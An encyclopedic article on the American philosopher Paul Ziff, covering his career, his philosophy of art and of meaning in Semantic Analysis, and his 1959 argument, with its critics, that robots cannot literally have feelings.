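# Paul Ziff: his career, his philosophy of language and art, and his argument about robots

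## Who was Paul Ziff, and what did he write about?

Paul Ziff (1920–2003) was an American painter and philosopher who wrote on language, art and the mind. He trained as an artist in New York, earned a doctorate in philosophy at Cornell University in 1951 and taught for the last eighteen years of his career at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Philosophers of language know him for *Semantic Analysis* (1960), a book on how to establish what a word means. Many students know him only from "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), a five-page paper in which he argued that a robot cannot literally feel anything. His first papers were about art, and he was still publishing on it in the late 1980s.

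### Career

Ziff came from New York City and studied art there from 1937 to 1939, at Columbia University and the Master Institute. He worked as an artist until 1942, with some support from the Solomon R. Guggenheim Foundation, and then served in the United States Coast Guard. After the war he went to Cornell, where he earned a bachelor's degree in fine arts in 1949 and a PhD in 1951. In the obituary *Paul Ziff Remembered*, his former student Douglas Dempster calls Cornell the turning point of his career, though Ziff kept painting and drawing all his life. At Cornell he studied painting with J. M. Hanson, an English artist. In philosophy he worked with Max Black, as Dale Jamieson (1994) records in the preface to *Language, Mind, and Art*, a volume of essays by Ziff's colleagues, students and friends.

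Philosophy in the English-speaking world was changing its methods in those years. Ordinary-language philosophers approached philosophical problems by examining how people actually use the words in them. They suspected that many questions of the form "What is X?" rest on the mistaken assumption that one word must stand for one kind of thing. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who taught at Cambridge, gave the best-known example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked his readers to look at board games, card games and ball games and see whether all of them have anything in common. He thought they do not, but that they have similarities that overlap and criss-cross, as build, eye colour and gait do among relatives. He called these similarities "family resemblances". If he was right, people can use the word "game" without a definition. Black had made a similar argument about the word "science" in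 1949, and Ziff acknowledged its influence, as Maurice Mandelbaum (1965) notes in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*.

After Cornell, Ziff spent two years at the University of Michigan, teaching and working as a research assistant on a project about language and symbolism. He then taught at Harvard until 1959, taking leave in 1955 to study at Oxford, which was the centre of ordinary-language philosophy at the time, and in 1958 to teach at Princeton. From 1959 to 1964 he was at the University of Pennsylvania, where the philosopher Nelson Goodman was a colleague, though he spent 1962–63 in Rome on a Guggenheim Fellowship. He was next at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (1964–68) and the University of Illinois at Chicago (1968–70). He then became William Rand Kenan Jr. Professor at the University of North Carolina, where he stayed until he retired in 1988.

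Dempster describes Ziff's professional manner as abrasive and combative, and says that his gift for the lethal counterexample earned him an unflattering entry in the *Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary that turns philosophers' names into words. Ziff's first commandment to students and colleagues was "Say nothing false." Jamieson, who arrived at Chapel Hill as a graduate student in 1970 and got a B-minus in his first course with Ziff, thought he was aggressive mostly towards people with large reputations, to whom he could be brutal, and was demanding but kind with beginners. Ziff put up struggling students in his house and sometimes helped them with money. For two years Jamieson brought him dissertation pages at four in the afternoon, almost every week, and learned to be happy if a paragraph or two survived. Jamieson also admits that many of Ziff's most devoted students left philosophy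 or wrote less than people had hoped, in part, he thinks, because they could not stand the intensity for long.

Paul Benacerraf, who became a leading philosopher of mathematics, did graduate work with Ziff and Hilary Putnam, according to Princeton University's *Paul Benacerraf* (2025). In his essay for Jamieson's volume, Benacerraf remembered Ziff as obsessed with truth and patient with students.

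### Books

Dempster passes on a count by the philosopher Douglas Stalker: six books, 38 articles, five discussion pieces and 14 reviews. The books are these.

- *Semantic Analysis* (1960), his main work, on how to find out what words mean, with a long final study of "good".
- *J. M. Hanson* (1962), 33 plates of his old teacher's paintings, with an essay in which Ziff called Hanson an English Romantic working in the tradition of cubism and geometric abstraction.
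- *Philosophic Turnings* (1966), thirteen essays, many of them on art and the mind, including "The Feelings of Robots".
- *Understanding Understanding* (1972), eight papers on how people understand what others say.
- *Epistemic Analysis* (1984), a theory of knowledge built around the word "know".
- *Antiaesthetics* (1984), eleven papers on art, with a subtitle that refers to a painting of a cow by the French artist Jean Dubuffet.

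The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Paul Ziff* adds a seventh, *Moralities*, which came out in 2004, the year after his death.

### Is the painting the work of art?

Ziff published *Art and the "Object of Art"* (1951) in the journal *Mind* the same autumn he finished his doctorate. In it he argued against the claim, accepted by several prominent philosophers of the time, that a painting is not the work of art. The reasoning behind the claim is that the canvas is flat, while the landscape in the picture has great depth, and nothing can be both flat and deep. On this view, the work of art must be something other than the canvas, perhaps an object that exists only in the viewer's imagination.

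In Ziff's view, these are two descriptions of one object. A carpenter building a crate for the picture calls it flat and a critic calls it deep, but they don't contradict each other because they are answering different questions. Recognizing this removes the reason for believing in a second, ghostly object. The paper soon reappeared in William Elton's *Aesthetics and Language* (1954), a collection that applied the methods of British linguistic philosophy to problems about art.

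### Can anyone define art?

In his next paper, "The Task of Defining a Work of Art" (1953), Ziff doubted that art can be defined in the traditional way, by necessary and sufficient conditions: a list of features such that every work of art has all of them and nothing else does. He began with a case that nobody would dispute, Nicolas Poussin's painting *The Rape of the Sabine Women*, and described what makes it so clear. Mandelbaum quotes the description, which has seven parts. The work is a painting. Poussin made it deliberately, with obvious skill and care. He meant it to hang where people could look at it and admire it, and it does hang, or has hung, in a gallery where people do so. It depicts a mythological scene and has a complex formal structure. Finally, it is a good painting, by which Ziff meant simply that it is worth contemplating and studying in the way people do with such pictures.

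Then he asked which of these a work of art must have, and concluded that no particular one is necessary. A vase, for instance, is not a painting, an abstract canvas depicts no scene, a novel is not hung in a gallery, and a bad picture can still be a work of art. Ziff even said that a poem, a novel or a piece of music is not a work of art in the same sense as a painting, a statue or a vase.

Mandelbaum thought that Ziff had looked for the common feature in the wrong place. Someone telling fortunes may lay out cards just as a solitaire player does, but only the solitaire player is playing a game. The difference is their purpose, which an onlooker cannot see from the cards. Family resemblance also depends on something an onlooker cannot see, because people who look alike are a family only if they share ancestry. In the same way, what works of art share might be a relation between the maker,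 the object and an audience. Mandelbaum added that Ziff had relied on such a relation without noticing. Ziff's description of the Poussin leaves out its weight and insurance value because he already assumed that what matters in a painting is the qualities the painter meant people to find when they contemplate it. On this account, Ziff already had a small theory of art, but he split it into seven separate features and then reported that no single feature was present in every work. Mandelbaum also thought that printing a poem or reading it aloud is much more like exhibiting a picture than a manufacturer's display of new fountain pens is.

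This is a serious objection, and the point about poems seems right, but there is a decent reply on Ziff's behalf. Three of his seven items already concern the maker and the audience: Poussin's care, his intention that people should look at the picture, and the fact that they do. So Ziff did not confine himself to what is visible on the canvas. Mandelbaum never produced the relation that all works of art share. He granted that it is hard to find a set of attributes that withstands criticism, and argued only that nobody had shown the search to be hopeless. We can also know which features of the Poussin are relevant without a definition, just as a doctor can know which symptoms count towards a diagnosis even if no one symptom appears in every patient.

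However, Ziff's survey establishes less than he wanted. It shows that nothing on his list is necessary, but it doesn't rule out a better list, and many philosophers have gone back to looking for one. Scepticism about defining art was an important part of aesthetics from the 1950s on. Its influence has since declined, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* reports that some unease persists.

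### What counts as a reason for calling a work good?

"Reasons in Art Criticism" (1958) builds on the last item in the description of the Poussin, that a good painting is one worth contemplating. The paper addresses a problem that the philosopher Arnold Isenberg had set out in 1949. When a critic says that a picture is good because it has a certain quality, the reason seems to require a general rule that any work with that quality is to that extent good. But no such rule is believable. Flatness, to use Anthony Cross's example in *Art Criticism as Practical Reasoning*, may count in favour of a painting by Piet Mondrian but would be a fault in a sculpture by Donald Judd. Without a rule, the critic's reason looks arbitrary.

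Ziff's answer starts from an analysis of what it means for a work to be good. He considers a person *p* who performs an action *a* in connection with an entity *e* under conditions *c*, such as George contemplating Jean Fouquet's *Madonna* in the gallery at Antwerp. On his analysis, *e* is good if and only if doing the relevant *a* under *c* is worthwhile for *p* for its own sake. A reason why *e* is good is a fact about *e* that makes doing *a* worthwhile.

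For paintings, the relevant actions are ways of looking, which Ziff called acts of "aspection". They include scanning, studying, surveying, inspecting and scrutinising. He estimated that English has about three hundred words for these acts, and he thought that was too few. Different pictures call for different acts. Viewers should attend to balanced masses in a Venetian painting, which has hardly any contours, and to line in a Florentine one. So when the critic calls the Mondrian flat, he is telling viewers to look at it in terms of space and giving them a reason to do so. He needs no general rule about flatness, because a fact that makes one way of looking at a particular picture worthwhile may not do the same for a sculpture.

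George Dickie, one of the best-known later theorists of art, was still examining Ziff's position thirty years later in *Evaluating Art*, according to the publisher's description of Dickie (1989). Cross has tried to revive the central idea, that critics give reasons for doing something more than reasons for believing something, but he thinks Ziff drew it too narrowly. Ziff tied the value of art to the experience of perceiving it, which fits painting much better than literature. A critic who points out the rich inner lives of George Eliot's characters is inviting readers to feel with them, not to look at something. Some works are also meant to promote moral understanding or social change, so engaging with them may be worthwhile as a means to those ends.

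Cross takes a harder problem from the philosopher Robert Hopkins. A comedian might teach an audience to enjoy an aria by hearing it as ridiculous. That gives them a worthwhile way of listening, but it is not criticism, because a critic is supposed to reveal what the work is really like. Cross replies that only reasons connected with appreciating the work *as art* should count. This probably rules out the comedian, though Cross concedes that he has no full account of which responses are appropriate to a work of art. His reply would be awkward for Ziff because it brings back the question from 1953 of what makes something a work of art, and Ziff had denied that this question has a single general answer.

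### Anything viewed

His later work made that question matter less. *Anything viewed* (Ziff, 1979) opens with an order to look at some dried dung and a baffled reply asking what for. Nobody would ask that about a sunset. Sunsets, wildflowers and leaping gazelles are customary objects of aesthetic attention, while greasy dishes and false teeth are not. Ziff argued that the difference is only custom, and that everything a person can view is equally fit for aesthetic attention.

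The view is less extravagant than it sounds, because calling a thing fit for aesthetic attention does not mean that attending to it will be enjoyable. *Carlson, Ch 3*, a set of course notes on Allen Carlson, who writes on the aesthetics of nature, makes this distinction. A pile of sticks in a wood is as proper an object of aesthetic attention as something an artist designed for the purpose, though it may be dull. The 1958 analysis already allowed for such objects, since it does not require *e* to be the work of an artist. Carlson used the doctrine against Don Mannison, who held that nature lies outside the aesthetic.

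Ziff reprinted the paper in *Antiaesthetics*, alongside essays on dance, sport and the identity of a piece of music. The Dubuffet cow was his example of "antiart", work that rejects what people had valued in earlier art. He was willing to count such work as art even if it rejected every feature that art now has, which is consistent with his earlier view that no feature of the Poussin was indispensable. Many of the book's essays return to the idea that much of what matters in art has no good analysis into necessary and sufficient conditions, and may never have one.

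Jamieson agreed with most of this. But he argued that while people can perhaps appreciate anything they can view, doing so is not always valuable in itself, because it also has to be morally acceptable. A bystander who admires the colours of a burning house while the family is still inside may be attending to them very well, but the admiration is not morally acceptable. Ziff could have accepted this objection without giving up his analysis by adding a moral requirement to the conditions *c*.

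## How did Ziff think we can find out what a word means?

Ziff's main book, *Semantic Analysis* (1960), grew out of a problem about paintings. His former student Douglas Stalker told the story to Richard Marshall in *Philosophical Debunking*. Since graduate school Ziff had been thinking about the reasons a work of art is good or bad, so he wanted to know what the phrase "good painting" means. "Reasons in Art Criticism" gave one answer. But people also call hammers, feelings and drugs good, so he then asked what the word "good" means in English. He decided that it means answering to certain interests, and then worked out a method for confirming this. The book presents these results in the opposite order, with the method in the first five chapters and "good" in the sixth.

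Ziff needed a method because the existing theories of meaning were not much use. On one popular view, a word's meaning is the thing it refers to, but "run", "to" and "lazy" don't refer to anything. On another, its meaning is the response it produces in hearers, but nobody had managed to say what response "grass" regularly produces. William Alston (1962) thought a few elementary examples like these were enough to refute every earlier attempt, as he wrote in *Ziff's Semantic Analysis*, an article-length review.

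### Regularities in talk

Ziff started from what he called regularities, which are cases of two things going together always or nearly always. Some regularities hold among words alone. For example, "meadow" turns up where English speakers put nouns. The regularities that matter most for meaning connect words with people, situations or events. When someone says "Pass the salt", for instance, salt is almost always present. Alston suspected that Ziff relied on regularities because they make claims about meaning testable. In principle, anyone could check such claims by watching what people say and what is going on when they say it.

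Ziff's method begins with whole utterances. An utterance is "a stretch of a person's talk bounded by silence at both ends", roughly a spoken sentence. Alston gives a good reason for starting there. People say "shirt" when asking for a shirt, wishing they had one or remarking that the ancient Romans had none, and these occasions have nothing interesting in common. Regularities about whole utterances still have exceptions, because people joke, lie and make mistakes. So a regularity in Ziff's sense has the form "if someone utters *u*, then generally such-and-such is the case".

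Many regularities of this form have nothing to do with meaning, and Ziff used two principles to exclude them. According to the Principle of Conventionality, a regularity can bear on meaning only if speakers can depart from it at will. Suppose a woman feels distress whenever she says "date". She cannot choose not to feel it, so the regularity is a fact about her rather than the word.

The Principle of Composition deals with a subtler case. When someone says "The cat is on the mat", a discussion of philosophy or grammar is generally under way, because people rarely say it in other settings. The first principle does not exclude this regularity, since speakers could depart from it whenever they liked. The Principle of Composition does, because it requires that similarities between utterances reflect similarities between the conditions that go with them. "The dog is on the mat" goes with some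 canine being on some mat. "The cat is on the mat" has the same structure, so it should go with some feline being on some mat.

This is how Ziff connected whole utterances with their parts. As Alston explains, speakers immediately understand sentences they have never met before, presumably because the words and structure of a new sentence are a guide to what it means. The drawback is that some of Ziff's pairings no longer describe anything an observer would find. He called these pairings "projections", because they describe what would generally be true if people mostly used each sentence for its primary purpose and seldom used it in lies, poems or grammar lessons.

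Alston found two gaps here. First, "some rabbit is on some mat" has the same structure as "some canine is on some mat", so similarity of structure does not explain why the cat sentence should go with a feline. Second, although it is natural to turn to other utterances, such as "That is my cat", where observers do find cats, the Principle of Composition as Ziff stated it does not explain why these should settle the matter. Ziff admitted that the idea of structural similarity needed more work.

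The other gap concerns sentences such as "George K. crossed the Hudson at 2 A.M. on October 20, 1943". This sentence is either true every time someone utters it or false every time. Ziff introduced projections to handle such sentences, but a projection describes what holds in a standard case, and here nothing separates the standard cases from the rest.

### From utterances to words

Ziff used two notions to get from utterances to words. A word's distributive set is, roughly, the collection of utterances in which it occurs. For "tiger", this includes "That is a tiger" and "I want a tiger". A word's contrastive set is, roughly, the words that could replace it in those utterances, which for "tiger" includes "lion".

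These ideas came from structural linguistics, a field in which Ziff had read widely. Structural linguists collected utterances, divided them into their smallest meaningful parts and studied where each part can occur and what can replace it. Ziff did not adopt the field's theories of meaning unchanged. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had defined the meaning of a form as the situation in which a speaker utters it together with the response it produces, but Ziff's regularities allow for exceptions, and he did not expect one situation to accompany every use of a word.

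The tiger example shows why he needed comparisons. When someone says "That is a tiger", one can expect a tiger, or something like one, to be there. When someone says "I want a tiger", one can expect only a person who wants a tiger. It is hard to see anything that these two situations share. So Ziff compared each utterance with another that differs from it in a single word:

1. Take the conditions that go with "That is a tiger" and set aside those that also go with "That is a lion". One of the conditions left over is being striped.
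2. Do the same with "I want a tiger" and "I want a lion". A person who wants a tiger wants something striped, and a person who wants a lion does not.
3. Repeat this with many other pairs. If the same difference keeps turning up, it is what "tiger" contributes.

Ziff added safeguards against irrelevant differences. "Cinema" has six letters and "movie" has five, but this has no bearing on what either word means.

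He also thought that a word can have meaning without having *a* meaning. In his usage, a word has meaning if it makes the same difference in many contexts. It has a meaning only if that difference yields a tight set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and "tiger" does not meet this condition. Ziff asked readers to imagine that their lives depended on showing a bad-tempered dictator an animal that was unmistakably a tiger. They would choose one with stripes and four legs, not one an inch high. Such features would make a decent dictionary entry, but the entry would describe an ideal tiger. A tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. Ziff had made much the same point about works of art in 1953. Alston valued the distinction but doubted that English speakers use "has meaning" and "has a meaning" to mark it.

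### The word "good"

In the last chapter Ziff collected a large number of utterances containing "good" and asked which of them sound odd. "That is a good feeling", "That is a good pattern" and "That is a good cadaver" sound fine, but "That is a good ache", "That is a good molecule" and "That is a good corpse" do not. Cadavers and corpses are both dead bodies, but the word "cadaver" suggests a body for dissection, and so what a medical student might want from it, while "corpse" suggests no such use.

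Ziff hypothesized that "good" is associated with the condition of answering to certain interests. The word does not specify which interests. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2023) adopts this analysis in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons* and explains how speakers make clear which interests they mean. In "That is a good hammer", the noun is enough, because people want hammers for driving nails. A hammer with the right weight and balance, and a handle that doesn't cause blisters, answers to that interest. Sometimes a speaker adds a qualification, as in "good for cutting bread". In other cases only the context identifies the interest. "That is a good pebble" is puzzling by itself, but it makes sense if the speaker is looking for a pebble of the right size to use as a counterweight.

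The odd utterances probably work in the same way. A chemist looking for a new drug can call a molecule good, and a runner may speak of a good ache after training. These examples support Ziff's analysis, since each utterance stops sounding odd once the thing has an interest to answer to. They also show that an utterance can sound odd merely because the hearer has not thought of a suitable context.

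On this analysis, "good" has the same meaning across very different uses. A "good spy" may be someone skilled at spying, or a decent person who spies only for a good cause. The two readings differ in the interests involved, so the word doesn't need two senses. The speaker doesn't have to share those interests, and can call somebody a good assassin without approving of assassination.

Scanlon uses Ziff's analysis to deal with a well-known problem for theories that explain goodness in terms of reasons. Suppose an evil demon will torture anyone who does not buy hammers from his firm. Everybody then has an excellent reason to choose those hammers, but the threat does not make them good hammers. On Ziff's account, this is because appeasing the demon is not one of the interests people have in hammers as hammers.

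Judith Jarvis Thomson, another moral philosopher, objected that a good pebble is not good *of its kind*, because being a pebble sets no standard. Scanlon accepts the point, but it barely weakens Ziff's account, because Ziff was asking what "good" means and had already allowed the context to supply the interests when the noun does not.

### Intuitions and rules

Ziff used intuitions about what sounds odd to find hypotheses, but officially he treated them only as suggestions. Proof was supposed to come from finding the regularities that the odd utterances depart from. If two speakers have different intuitions about a word, they can check how people use it.

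Alston points out that Ziff never applies that test in the chapter on "good". Ziff presents no evidence about what English speakers regularly do, and he does not restate his conclusion as a difference between sets of conditions, as the earlier chapters require. He supports his analysis by showing that it explains which utterances sound odd to him and his readers. The examples are convincing, but his method was meant to improve on this kind of evidence.

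Ziff also denied that the regularities are rules of language. Unlike a rule, which prescribes what speakers ought to say, a regularity is only a pattern in what generally happens. He dismissed rules in an appendix to the first chapter. Alston thought he did so too quickly and with too narrow an idea of what a rule is. Alston also thought rules would suit Ziff's practice better, because when Ziff sorted utterances into acceptable and odd ones, he was in effect asking which norm the odd ones break.

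The choice limited what Ziff could later say about robots. In his theory, a deviant utterance departs from what speakers generally do, but hearers may still understand it. Irony is one of his examples. When someone calls Professor Dimwit "very bright", everyone can tell that the speaker thinks he is a fool. So if "The robot feels tired" sounds odd, Ziff cannot simply say that the rules of English forbid it. He has to explain why it is odd and what that implies about robots.

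### Reception

Ziff prepared the book with great care. According to Stalker, he read the manuscript from the last sentence to the first, asking what each one meant and whether it was true. Alston still found a mistake, a reference to 400 A.D. as a century. By 1967 the book had gone through five hardback printings.

Alston praised the book as an account of meaning that "one can take seriously", and he predicted that later work on the subject might build on it or react against it but could not ignore it. His main objection was to the step from utterances to words. When "That is a tiger" is compared with "That is a lion", the leftover condition is that some animal is striped. When "I want a tiger" is compared with "I want a lion", it is that the speaker *wants* something striped, which can be true even when nothing striped is nearby. Ziff made these different conditions look the same by treating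 being striped as a condition in its own right, but nobody can check whether it holds without knowing what has to be striped. So the comparisons fail to produce the common element that Ziff had introduced them to find.

Ziff could avoid this problem by saying that a word contributes part of a condition. He already paired utterances with sentences that describe the conditions, and in both cases replacing "lion" with "tiger" adds "striped" to the description, though in a different place in each. The comparisons would then work. However, an observer cannot see part of a description in the way they can see whether there is salt on the table, so Ziff would lose some of the direct connection with observation that made regularities attractive.

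Alston also thought that Ziff used "deviation" for too many things. A person may say "Pass the salt" while reciting a poem, or because he wrongly believes there is salt on the table, or because he has confused the words "salt" and "sugar". The first speaker has made no mistake, the second is wrong about the table, and only the third is wrong about English. Alston recommended tying each regularity to a speech act, such as asking for salt, as well as to the words. Ziff could have adopted this without giving up regularities.

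Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language who worked closely with the new generative grammar, wrote an eighteen-page review for the linguistics journal *Language*. He called the book a pioneer work because it was the first to propose a systematic, empirically based theory of meaning within structural linguistics. Paul Benacerraf also valued the attempt to be systematic, and called it the first of its kind. Stalker told Marshall that Katz, Benacerraf and Alston also had criticisms, and that the Cambridge philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe disliked the approach. A brief notice in the *Review of Metaphysics*, *Semantic Analysis [Book Review]* (1961), objected that Ziff never defended his blend of philosophical analysis and empirical linguistics.

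Ziff did not reply to these reviews. Stalker wanted to defend the theory in his dissertation, but Ziff told him to write about Noam Chomsky's deep structure instead, since Ziff already knew what was in his own book. Other philosophers soon stopped discussing the theory. Stalker believes that they avoided it without refuting it and that the criticisms have answers. He may be right that they avoided it, but Alston's objection about the stripes seems to require changing the theory.

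Hilary Putnam made a larger claim for the book in his 1997 paper "A Half Century of Philosophy, Viewed from Within". He recalled that in the early 1960s a "Ziffian image of meanings as a recursive system" became part of the vocabulary of the young analytic philosophers around him. A recursive system has a limited number of rules that can apply again to their own results, so it can cover an unlimited number of sentences. Putnam added that Ziff brought this idea into semantics, although Donald Davidson usually gets the credit.

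The dates support him. According to Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, Davidson made his proposal in "Truth and Meaning" (1967). Ziff had published the Principle of Composition seven years earlier. Putnam was also there at the time, and is a good witness to what his colleagues were talking about. But the principle only requires the conditions for similar utterances to be similar, without supplying the rules that would generate those conditions. Ziff himself said at the end of the book that he still needed an adequate theory of syntactic structure. Davidson's proposal was more definite. He wanted to use a formal theory of truth, modelled on the logician Alfred Tarski's work, to determine the conditions under which each sentence of a language is true. So Ziff has a good claim to the general idea in this period, but not to Davidson's way of carrying it out.

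Ziff's later work on language focused more on speakers and hearers. In *On H. P. Grice's Account of Meaning* (1967), he criticised Paul Grice's attempt to explain meaning through intentions. According to *Grice on Meaning*, Grice held that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce a belief in the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. *Understanding Understanding* (1972) is about how hearers understand what someone says, and especially how much they have to ignore. If someone says that a cheetah can outrun a man, a lame cheetah does not refute it, because hearers know that the speaker is leaving such cases out. In *Epistemic Analysis* (1984), Ziff examined "know" as he had examined "good". He held that the word has a single meaning, being in a position to know, whether one knows a fact, a person or how to do something. On his account, a person knows that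 *p* if and only if *p* is true and the person is in a position to safely discount any possibility of being wrong about it. This account leaves out justification, which most philosophers at the time regarded as essential to knowledge. It also gave Ziff a reply to the sceptic, since a possibility of error does not rule out knowledge if one can safely discount it.

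## Why did Ziff say that a robot cannot have feelings?

Ziff published "The Feelings of Robots" in January 1959, while he was still at Harvard, in *Analysis*, a British journal of very short papers. Some catalogues, including PhilArchive in its entry for J. J. C. Smart's reply, *Professor Ziff on robots*, wrongly date Ziff's paper to 1958, probably because volume 19 of the journal began in the autumn of that year. The logician Alan Ross Anderson (1964) reprinted the paper with two replies in his anthology *Minds and Machines*.

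Ziff wanted robots that nobody could regard as borderline cases, so he described automata that are beyond doubt machines, which people have programmed and assembled from manufactured parts. They run on tiny solar batteries. In other respects they can be as much like people as the reader wants. Dressed and masked, they move and talk so convincingly that an ordinary person would take them for human beings, but under the masks they are metal. The philosopher Douglas Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, notes that by choosing clear cases Ziff avoids difficulties over things such as viruses, which are hard to class as living or nonliving. Ziff was asking whether something that is plainly a machine could feel tired or bored.

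### The argument from language

He first argued that it could not, because of what the words mean. The argument has four steps.

1. A robot is a mechanism, so it is not a living creature. It can break down, but it cannot die.
2. When someone says "She feels tired", hearers can generally infer that the speaker is talking about a living creature. In Ziff's terms, the linguistic environment "… feels tired" is generally open only to expressions that refer to living creatures.
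3. Suppose someone says "The robot feels tired" and means it literally. From "the robot", hearers can infer that the thing is not alive. From "feels tired", they can infer that it is.
4. The speaker has therefore implied a contradiction, so nobody can literally say of a robot that it feels tired.

As Long stresses, Ziff's claim is about meaning, not about whether a robot with feelings would be too complicated or expensive to build.

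Ziff made similar claims about actions. He said that robots may calculate, but they will not literally reason. They may take things without literally borrowing them, and voice apologies without literally making any. Long thinks that Ziff was contrasting physical performances with intentional actions. Borrowing fits this reading well, since someone who borrows a book takes it and intends to return it.

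The life requirement, the thesis that only living things can have feelings or other mental states, does not explain these examples by itself, since a cat is alive and cannot apologise either. Ziff's reason was that only persons can do these things and that robots, by hypothesis, are not persons. This is less convincing than his argument about tiredness, because everyone who imagines a robot agrees that it is a machine, but whether a machine could be a person is part of the dispute.

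Ziff saw an easy way around his own argument, because speakers can cancel what their words normally imply. If someone says that the robot, which is a machine and not a living creature, feels tired, no one will infer that the robot is alive. Ziff said that "feels tired" then has its usual meaning, except that hearers can no longer infer that the subject is alive.

This large concession means that "The robot feels tired" is contradictory only if the words keep all their usual implications. A speaker who says it without implying that the robot is alive still says something about the robot, and it may be true. Most people who wonder whether robots have feelings would accept this version of the question, and Ziff spent the rest of the paper on it.

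### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Ziff did not think he could dismiss a robot's imitation of a tired man, however good, just by saying that behaviour has nothing to do with feelings. In "About Behaviourism" (*Analysis*, 1958), he had defended behaviourism against two popular objections. Behaviourists explain talk about the mind as talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. On the strictest version, as Putnam (1968) describes it in *Brains and Behavior*, people could translate everything they say about mental events into statements about actual or potential behaviour.

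Ziff began with an old joke in which one behaviourist says to another, "You feel fine. How do I feel?" He thought the joke contained two bad arguments against behaviourism. The first is that if feelings were a matter of behaviour, people would have to watch themselves to find out what they feel, and they don't. But people usually know that they are sitting down or humming without watching themselves, so a behaviourist can agree that they know their feelings without observation. The second is that a behaviourist would have to be able to tell how someone feels just by looking at him. A behaviourist can reply that the relevant behaviour includes what the man did yesterday and what he would do in other circumstances, which nobody can see at a glance.

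"The Feelings of Robots" describes two people who visit an actor at home while he is rehearsing the part of a grieving man. One of them does not know that he is an actor and asks why he is so miserable. The other replies that he isn't, but cannot point to anything in the room that proves it. The second visitor is relying on knowledge of the man from other occasions. Ziff used this case to answer a challenge he found in Alan Turing's work, which was to name a test that a machine would fail. He replied that a robot's behavior, like the actor's, could be flawless and still be only a performance.

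The actor shows that behaviour can mislead, but the example is less helpful for robots. The second visitor knows that the actor is not grieving partly because she knows how he behaves when he is not rehearsing. If a robot always acts like a person, no such comparison is possible. Ziff therefore needed another reason for treating everything a robot does as a performance, and he looked for it in how people make robots.

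### The argument from programming

Ziff imagined a laboratory in which engineers take robots apart, exchange their parts and programs, and remove their memories. They find that a robot's behaviour depends mainly on how they programmed it, and that they can program it to behave in any way they like. They could make it act tired after lifting a feather but not a ton, or after lifting blue things but not green ones. They could also decide whether a robot that acts tired then needs a rest or more work.

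Hard work generally makes people tired, and rest relieves the tiredness. Ziff said that what causes tiredness in a robot depends on the whim of its maker. It would be silly to report that some robots tire almost at once while others never do, as if this were a discovery about their constitutions, because the report would really be about the engineers' choices. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

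This argument would apply to living things too. If a biologist could design animals that yawned on whatever cue she chose, their yawning would be equally poor evidence of how they felt, so the argument does not start from the life requirement. But without that requirement, it shows at most that acting tired is no evidence that a robot feels tired. Ziff had insisted that a man can feel tired when nothing shows it, so the lack of evidence does not prove that a robot feels nothing. To conclude that no robot could feel anything, he needed a further premise. The obvious candidate is that only living things have feelings, which he had just allowed speakers to set aside.

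Also, the fact that makers could build a robot to act tired at any time does not mean that they have. A mechanic could wire a fuel gauge to show any reading, but that is no reason to distrust a gauge properly connected to a float in the tank. Similarly, a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather is a poorer candidate for tiredness than one that slows down when its motors overheat, avoids heavy loads afterwards and recovers with rest, even if the maker could have built the second robot differently. The second robot might still feel nothing, but the feather example gives no reason to think so.

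In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) reports a similar argument that the moral philosopher Kurt Baier made in 1962. Suppose a robot acts as if it were enjoying itself whenever a certain part of it jangles. Engineers could easily reprogram it to act as if the jangling hurt, so, Baier argued, the jangling cannot be intrinsically pleasant the way some human sensations are. Putnam replied that such a change may be easy if the state is confined to some outlying part, but impossible if it is a highly structured state of the whole brain. Ziff's example is open to the same reply. It would be simple to make a robot yawn after lifting a feather, but much harder to make lifting the feather bring on everything that goes with tiredness, such as poor attention and a reluctance to start new tasks, without changing the rest of the robot's behaviour.

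Ziff also said that a robot could no more mean what it said than a phonograph record could. Putnam discusses this comparison without naming Ziff, and objects that it ignores robots that learn. He imagines a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn baby and grows up among people. If it invents a joke, people who laugh are not appreciating the programmer's wit, because the programmer never thought of the joke and only made a system that could produce new ones. Ziff granted, in a parenthesis, that quirks in a robot's circuits or an ill-conceived program might have consequences its maker had not foreseen. But he treated this as a small qualification, and unforeseen consequences could account for most of what a learning robot does.

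Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, argues that progress in artificial intelligence has not settled the dispute, because Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology. This is true of his argument from language, which applies to any machine. His argument from programming is more vulnerable to such progress, because it assumes that a robot's makers can decide in advance how it will behave.

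Critics sometimes reply to arguments of this type that human beings are mechanisms too. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, points out that a neuron fires only when its stimulation passes a threshold. So if mechanical behaviour ruled out a mind, people would not have minds either. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to mechanism as such, but Ziff's objection was that somebody chose what the mechanism would do.

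Hamilton also maintains that Kismet and Leonardo, two robots designed at MIT to express emotions, really have emotions, because they evaluate events in relation to their needs and goals and act accordingly. But he concedes that they have no subjective feelings, and Ziff's claim was that robots cannot have feelings.

### The replies of April 1959

*Analysis* printed two short replies in its April issue. The first, "Professor Ziff on Robots", was by J. J. C. Smart, who was then defending the theory that sensations are brain processes. The second, "Robots Incorporated", was by his younger brother Ninian, a philosopher of religion.

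J. J. C. Smart asked his readers to pretend that the story of Adam and Eve is literally true. God would then have made them, so they would be artefacts, and in that sense robots. But nobody who believes the story thinks that Adam and Eve had no feelings.

Ziff had a good answer to this objection to his argument from language. Adam and Eve, unlike his robots, were living creatures, whoever made them. The example is a bigger problem for his argument from programming. If God chose all of Adam's dispositions, including what would tire him, then Adam's behaviour depended on his maker as much as any robot's does. Ziff could say, as many theologians do, that God left Adam free, but then he would have to consider making the same exception for a robot whose maker left it to learn for itself.

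Putnam later generalised this objection. He wrote that arguments such as the one from programming rely on robots being artefacts whose makers selected their behaviour in advance. Human beings might turn out to be like that too. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated everything we say, these arguments would imply that we are not conscious, which Putnam thought absurd.

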